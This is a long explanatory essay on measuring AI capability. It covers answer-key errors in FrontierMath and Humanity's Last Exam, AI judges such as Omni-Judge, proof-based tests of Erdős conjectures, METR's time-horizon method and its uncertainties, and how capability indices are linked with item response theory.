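Anyone who suspects that a coding test rejected a good program can run the program to check. An error in the answer key to a research-level mathematics exam is much harder to notice, because few people can solve the problem and it may take them days. The questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were meant to be at the limit of what human experts can answer. Both answer keys contained many errors, and AI systems helped find them.

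### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI had expert mathematicians write new problems for FrontierMath and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that AI systems wouldn't be trained on them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 in Tier 4, which covers research-level mathematics.

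A system can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Marking is quick and cheap because nobody has to read the reasoning, but the score depends entirely on one stored answer.

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to take at least several years to solve the hardest ones.

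OpenAI paid for much of the work on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Keeping the problems secret therefore protects the benchmark less well against OpenAI than against its rivals. The holdout set provides a partial check, since it would be suspicious if an OpenAI model did much better on the other 250.

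### Errors in 147 of 350 problems

Epoch AI originally put the error rate at 7% to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June:

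| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The 42% may include some errors that didn't change anyone's score. But if every error caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4 and 57% on the other tiers. A system that could solve 90% of Tier 4 would have scored about 56%, and most readers would have concluded that it failed on nearly half of research-level problems.

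When the answer key is wrong, every system that finds the right answer loses credit, so the error can lower all the strong systems' scores without changing their order. That may not matter to someone choosing between two models, but someone who wants to know whether AI can do research-level mathematics needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

Broken problems can also affect how systems rank. With 42% of the problems broken, a real gap of ten points between two systems shrinks to about six, which chance can more easily hide. A weaker system can also get credit for a wrong answer that matches the key.

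### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers dozens of subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes HLE as designed to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that it was meant to replace saturated tests such as MMLU.

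Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* drew more than 70,000 question submissions with $500,000 in prizes. Only the 13,000 questions that several leading models got wrong went to human reviewers. The reviewers, who all had graduate degrees, narrowed these down further. The exam was finalized at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after a public search for errors.

The filter was meant to remove easy questions, but it also raised the proportion of faulty ones. A correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so models nearly always fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys. Nearly all of those 2,100 questions would reach the reviewers, making up about 16% of the 13,000 they saw.

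A later check had a similar side effect. If a model could answer a question only by searching the web, and the answer was easy to find, the makers removed the question. This removed questions whose answers the web confirmed but kept those whose answers it contradicted.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, which decay in about a millisecond, and chemists predict that it would be a solid rather than a gas at room temperature. The exam's makers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Even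 18% is large compared with the differences between leading models' scores.

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, every model scored below 10%. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a score of 46.4%, according to Wikiwand's article on the exam, and the best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard has since reached 54.8%. The leaderboard gives a margin of error of 1.9 points, but that covers only chance variation, not the systematic error caused by wrong answers in the key.

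Wrong answers in the answer key also distort the exam's second measure, calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A model that gives a correct answer with 95% confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The leading model's calibration error is 39%, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of that comes from errors in the key.

HLE's makers now maintain two revised versions. HLE-Rolling is updated continually as outside experts report problems, and its September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. HLE-Diamond is a fixed set of 1,000 refined questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which includes Diamond in an index of AI capabilities, warns that the scores aren't comparable with its earlier HLE results. Those used 2,158 text-only questions, whereas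 272 of Diamond's questions have images. Artificial Analysis scores every model on all 1,000 questions, even if it can't see images, so a text-only model is unlikely to score above 73%.

### When the system knows more than the marker

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks, including the physics questions from HLE. In most of the audited cases where a model had been marked wrong, the question, the official answer or the grading was at fault. After the physicists corrected or excluded the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the HLE questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a test of condensed matter physics. Part of the increase could come from the exclusions, because the corrected scores cover only the questions they kept.

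Some simple arithmetic shows why errors like these matter more as systems improve. Let a be the share of questions that a system really answers correctly, and e the share of wrong answers in the key. Assume that the errors are spread evenly over easy and hard questions and that the system never makes the same mistake as the key. Then:

score = a × (1 − e)

share of "wrong" answers that are really right = (a × e) / (1 − a + a × e)

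If 10% of the key is wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Score | "Wrong" answers that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |

Errors in the answer key account for most of a very strong system's apparent failures, but few of a weak system's. An auditor who reviews a weak system's failures may therefore conclude that the key is sound, which helps explain why the faults in CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified attracted attention so late.

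*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions for four dimensions. Two of the weaker systems reused the five-dimensional formulas.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong. They consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. Its one remaining failure is debatable. The problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

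This method finds errors only where the system and the expert disagree. If both make the same mistake, the system's answer counts as correct and nobody rechecks the problem. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### A judge that can't follow the answer

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level math problems and comes with Omni-Judge, an AI model trained to compare a system's answer with the official one. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the problems and then tested Omni-Judge.

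A mathematician went through the whole set twice. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a judge couldn't mark by comparing final answers. Some of these lacked a diagram, and some asked for a proof but had an official answer of only a few words, such as "Yes, proven". Others asked for an estimate. On one of those, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 in the original competition, but the judge marked it wrong.

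One problem asked for the smallest positive integer that didn't appear in any question at a particular competition. Nobody could work that out without seeing the question papers, but GPT-5 answered correctly, which suggests contamination.

Ballon and colleagues had five models answer the remaining 4,181 problems and marked the answers with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but not when Omni-Judge was. The judges disagreed most on the hardest problems.

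The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of those disagreements and found that, leaving aside faulty problems and official answers, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. That rate applies only to the disagreements, and the judges agreed on about 92% of all answers. GPT-5's total score was almost the same under both judges, so Omni-Judge must have accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, with many of these mistakes cancelling out.

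Omni-Judge most often failed to recognise that two answers were equivalent. In one case it didn't notice that two fractions were equal. Another was much harder, because the official answer and the model's answer were these two expressions:

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ and Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n

The first formula is n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number. For n = 3, both formulas give 4. The mathematicians confirmed with help from several AI models that the two are equal for every n.

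A better judge doesn't help if the official answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed. But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that includes this pair. As a judge, GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because it had been told to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

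The obvious remedy is to have strong AI systems check the answer key, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Physicists improved the thermometer in much the same way, but they didn't face the risk that models trained on similar data may share a mistake and flag a right answer as wrong. Epoch AI reduced this risk by having people review the flagged problems, but the reviewers have to be good enough to overrule the AI.

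### Tests without an answer key

Test designers can also do without an answer key. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its organisers have solved but not published, and has experts read complete proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty referees assessed 39 proofs from four AI systems in the second round. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems right. The count is inexact because referees could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. The referees also have to repeat this work for every new system.

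*FrontierMath: Open Problems* is Epoch AI's collection of 50 open problems whose solutions a computer can check. Each requires an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, with certain properties. The problem writers don't need to know the answers, so a system can solve problems that they couldn't.

The checking programs can still contain mistakes. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%.

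FrontierMath Erdős avoids both difficulties by requiring formal proofs. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A system can prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false one is still a valid problem. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures, and the other four systems scored zero.

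Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. In an earlier project, an AI system worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. Erdős's question was ambiguous about which definition of density applied, and nobody had to deal with that until a machine started answering it. The system disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and a third version is still open.

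The 3% also contrasts with AI's other results in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had believed the conjecture, so if he had written an answer key, the AI's answer would have been graded as wrong. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. In September AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

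These results show that AI can produce mathematics that no human had produced before. They are less useful for measuring how often it can do so, because companies announce successes and rarely report failures, costs or how much people helped. To avoid this selective reporting, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list, budget and software in advance. But their 3% score applies only to an attempt costing up to $300, and a system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the score could greatly understate what the system can do.

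The list also contains only problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who chose them, names the unit distance conjecture as one of three famous Erdős problems that AI had already solved. If he had drawn up the list a year earlier, it would probably have included those three, and the score would be higher. As with the ARC puzzles, the score is low partly because the problems were chosen from those that AI systems hadn't yet solved.

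An open problem can also be used only once, because later systems may have learned the published solution in training. If the designers remove solved problems, the remaining ones are probably harder, so a score of 3% next year won't mean the same as 3% now.

The problems also aren't equal steps on a scale, because some could be settled together. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and one new idea might settle all seven. Another three concern the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that points one unit apart never have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. If Astra proved that the answer was 6, that one theorem would also disprove the other two conjectures, and its score could rise from 3% to 7%.

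## Time horizons: measuring AI in hours of human work

A rise from 40% to 60% on a benchmark doesn't show how much harder the newly solved items were. METR tries to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the measure in March 2025, and the graph of models' time horizons has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

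A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. People often misread it as the length of time the model can work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes the results, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From the stopwatch to the curve

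The original 170 tasks came from three collections. The shortest 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from HCAST, ranged from a minute to 30 hours, and included fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes about nine minutes. The last seven, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

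METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. METR had no baselines for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

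p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the four-hour tasks, t/h is 4, so p = 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results don't fit exactly, so METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely.

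GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about mid-2029.

### Why hours might outlast percentages

A percentage score depends on the mix of tasks. A model that solves 70 of 100 tasks drops to 50% if the designers add 40 it can't do. Its horizon should hardly change, because the added tasks are long and the curve already predicts failure on them. METR can therefore add harder tasks without starting a new scale, which wasn't possible with the ARC puzzles or FrontierMath.

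Time horizons can also compare a far wider range of models than most benchmarks can. The horizon grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-2 and o3, whereas most benchmarks that challenge one of those models would be useless for the other. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common scale for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that it measures something real.

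A forecast of when AI will reach a given time horizon can be roughly right even if the measured horizons are far off. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates that if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted date would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 1.9 years at 207 days per doubling. But the same error matters a great deal to someone deciding which tasks to give a model today, because the model's horizon could be one hour or ten.

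Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human hours are a proper unit of time but aren't necessarily a proper unit of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises this problem for every measure of AI capability, much as Michell did for psychological tests.

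### The models outgrow the suite

In January 2026 METR revised the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. That left 228 tasks, with 31 of them at least eight hours long, up from 14. METR tested 14 models on the new suite, so it could compare the two versions directly. Four of them show the pattern, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

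| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new estimates mostly lie within the old intervals, which is roughly what Chang asks of a revised standard. But they fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it attributes to having no rigid rule for selecting them.

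The extra tasks narrowed the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But within a month METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which put the upper limit at 5.5 times the estimate. When a model solves nearly every task, the results can set a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit.

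In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that she didn't take the 12 hours literally. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March that forecast already seemed much too cautious to her.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its estimated time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR's results page has since carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

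METR's next update, published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If so, a horizon of one working month is about two doublings away and would arrive in 2027, two years earlier than the central forecast made in 2025.

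Timing people on longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 timed human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful times for a one-month task would take about six attempts. If the failures took as long as the successes, that would be 1,000 hours for one task, two-fifths of the total for all 170 tasks in METR's study. In the revised suite, METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest, even though long tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models.

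### Errors in the fit and in the human times

Near the top of the suite, doing worse on easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon, because it makes the curve flatter. Suppose the longest tasks take an hour and a model solves 80% of them. If it also solves 94% of 15-minute tasks, the curve reaches 50% at four hours. If it solves only 89% of the 15-minute tasks, the curve doesn't reach 50% until 16 hours, so the horizon is four times as long.

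Something similar happened when METR (2026), in a note on its modelling choices, replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. METR had also found a mistake in its calculation, an extra term that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it in March shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

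The same note estimates how other reasonable choices would change the results for recent models:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another type of curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Correct for noise in human times | Down by about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | Up by about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |
| Leave out the public tasks | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Down for most recent models |

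Because the human times are noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those where the person was unlucky or the researcher guessed too high. METR found that four-fifths of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so some of the "20-hour" tasks may really take ten hours. A model that solves them gets too long a horizon.

Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when the public tasks are excluded. This can be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of those tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, which ask for improvements to a program or model, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work in general. METR concluded that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

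*How to game the METR plot* makes the same complaint about an older model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. That range had only six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests. This shortage of tasks was a weakness of the suite, but it probably didn't distort the estimate much, since the horizon was still about an hour after METR added 73 tasks.

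Another error makes the time horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human times, so a person who gives up after ten hours has no effect on the task's recorded length. Hard tasks therefore look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizons of the models that solve them. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed attempts too in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That could cancel out much of the overstatement from noise. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

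### Half the time or four times out of five

An employer who can't check a model's work is unlikely to accept a 50% failure rate. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though they doubled at almost the same rate. Quoting only the 50% horizon therefore overstates what a model can do unsupervised, but the 80% horizon is too strict when one success in two tries is valuable and easy to check.

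The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which group a job belongs to can rely on the model much more, or much less, than the time horizon alone would justify.

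*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. Its argument is that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that unusually hard tasks lower a model's reliability more than easy ones raise it. METR's own checks don't support so large an error. When METR fitted the results in eleven other ways, including a rolling average of success rates, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied only about twofold.

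METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a single broken task could ruin the estimate. The chart therefore doesn't directly show how long a task AI can complete with the reliability that nuclear engineers and banks need.

### Whose hours, and what kind of work?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues timed some repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents' results matched the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon overstates the model's ability if it is compared with an experienced employee. METR accepts this and recommends comparing the model with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

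The choice of humans can affect the trend too. On SWE-bench Verified, where engineers estimated the task times instead of doing the tasks, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. METR found that the engineers had underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest repairs, which made weaker models look worse than they were and progress look faster.

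A more serious limitation is that a computer scores all the original tasks, while most work isn't scored that way. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as scarce resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones. METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work.

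The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are hard to convert into hours, because METR can't time a task until it has decided what counts as finishing it. METR has begun to gather other kinds of evidence, including a study of research speed published in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

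*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from a capability index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models in September. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

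Most of that criticism applies to the extrapolation. METR never measured an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and in March its figure for Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. But a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss, and it is in the same direction as the messiness results and Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Anyone who reads the horizon as the length of job a manager could hand to a model will probably overestimate the models by a wide margin.

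### Work that no person could do

Some work takes people a long time only because there is a lot of it. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Without this rule, anyone could lengthen a model's time horizon by combining short tasks. But the rule also means that the horizon doesn't reflect a model's ability to read a thousand contracts in a morning, which matters to a firm that has to check them.

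For a task that nobody has completed, METR uses a researcher's estimate. This is reasonable if the task is merely tedious and an expert can break it into steps of known length, but it makes much less sense for the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians worked on that problem for decades without solving it, so we know only that a human solution would have taken longer than anyone had yet spent. Now that the AI agents' solution is public, nobody can find out how much longer it would have taken.

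There may also be work that no person could do in any amount of time, perhaps because it requires holding more in mind at once than a brain can. The length t of such a task is infinite, so the formula gives a success rate of zero for any finite horizon. If a model succeeds even once, no finite horizon fits its results. Kwa and colleagues mention a related case, a future AGI whose horizon would be technically infinite because its success rate would never fall to 50%, however long the task. Two such systems would have the same horizon even if they differed greatly in ability.

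Researchers could switch to a new instrument where the old one fails, as with Bridgman's pressure gauges. One possibility is a latent scale, which infers how difficult tasks are from which models solve them. Researchers could check the scale against human hours on tasks people can do, then use it for tasks people can't do, where its numbers would no longer represent human working time.

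## Capability indices: keeping one scale while the tests are replaced

Many benchmarks stop separating the leading models within a year or two, but people still want to know how a model from 2026 compares with one from 2023. Capability indices combine many benchmarks into one number to make such comparisons possible. Artificial Analysis, a private firm that tests AI models, averages the scores on a set of current tests and replaces the set when it no longer separates the leading models, so the scale changes with each new set. Epoch AI keeps the old results and uses models that took both old and new tests to put everything on one latent scale, which represents underlying capability inferred from the scores. This scale carries over when tests are replaced, but it is harder to understand than an average, and the distances on it depend partly on assumptions that the test results can't confirm.

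### A new set of tests

Version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in January 2026, dropped three tests that AI companies liked to cite in their marketing: MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 with version 5:

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Dropped | GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (reasoning about long documents) |
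| Added | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks at a command line) |
| Revised | Humanity's Last Exam (now HLE-Diamond), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research-level physics) |
| Kept | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf (office work), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) |

The change greatly affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading model by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, although neither model had changed. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi fell from fourth place to ninth.

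Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights, so the gap also depends on whether Kimi counts as an open-weight model:

| Gap to the leading model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points | 12 points |
| Counting only released weights | 12 points | 26 points |

A careless reader could compare the two twelves and conclude that nothing had happened.

The gap widened partly because the new tests spread scores out more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points between its lowest and highest effort settings on the old version and 29 on the new one, while GPT-6.1 Sol's gain doubled from 10 points to 20. If every gap had grown in the same proportion, Kimi's 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points. At least half of the 12-point gap therefore seems to come from what the new tests measure.

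Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader when version 5 came out, by most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Kimi scored 37% and 34% on them, compared with 68% and 59% for Opus 5.5. The tests have weights of 10% and 15%, so they account for almost seven of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis lists neither test as private. The physicist Stephen Hsu, whom Pearl quotes, suggests that Chinese labs haven't made mathematics and science a priority, which fits these results better than an explanation based on private questions. Private questions may explain some of the rest, because 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which would hurt a model whose developer had trained it on public ones. On FrontierCode, which is private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

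The revision of CritPt shows how removing easy questions stretches a test's scale. Artificial Analysis discarded 30 of the 70 questions, all of which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Dropping them loses no information about how those seven compare, but it multiplies every gap between their scores by 70/40, or 1.75. It also lowers the scores. GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of the remaining 40 questions, or about 29. If it can also solve the 30 easy ones, it would score 84% on the full set. Weaker models can lose more. One that solves 20 of the easy questions and two of the hard ones would drop from 31% to 5%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it knows almost no physics.

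The average also hides differences between kinds of work. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but Raschka lists its scores as 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Each category makes up a quarter of the index, and a firm that wants help with office work has no reason to weight them equally.

### Linking tests through the models they share

Artificial Analysis ran the same models on both sets of tests, which makes it possible to link them. The usual method comes from item response theory, the kind of model that psychologists fit to ability tests. For AI, researchers often treat a whole benchmark as one item and use this formula:

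score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both:

| | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
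| Model A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

1. Set the difficulty of the old test at 0, and assume that both tests have a slope of 1.
2. Model A scored 50% on the old test, so its ability is 0. Model B scored 88%, which corresponds to an ability of 2.
3. Model B scored only 27% on the new test. The formula gives that score when ability is one unit below the difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 3.
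4. Model C scored 73% on the new test, which puts it one unit above the difficulty, at 4.

Models A and C never took the same test, but model B connects them. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so researchers need several shared models and estimate all the numbers together.

The formula also explains why progress seems to stall when a benchmark is nearly saturated. On the old test, models with abilities of 3, 4 and 5 would score 95.3%, 98.2% and 99.3%. An increase of 1 in ability can raise a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 2.9 percentage points, and going from 4 to 5 adds 1.1, or about one question on a 100-question test.

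Faulty questions distort this part of the scale badly. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model with an ability of 5 will score about 94% instead of 99.3%. Applying the formula without correcting for these errors will put its ability at 2.8.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its scale sets 0 at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense language test. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

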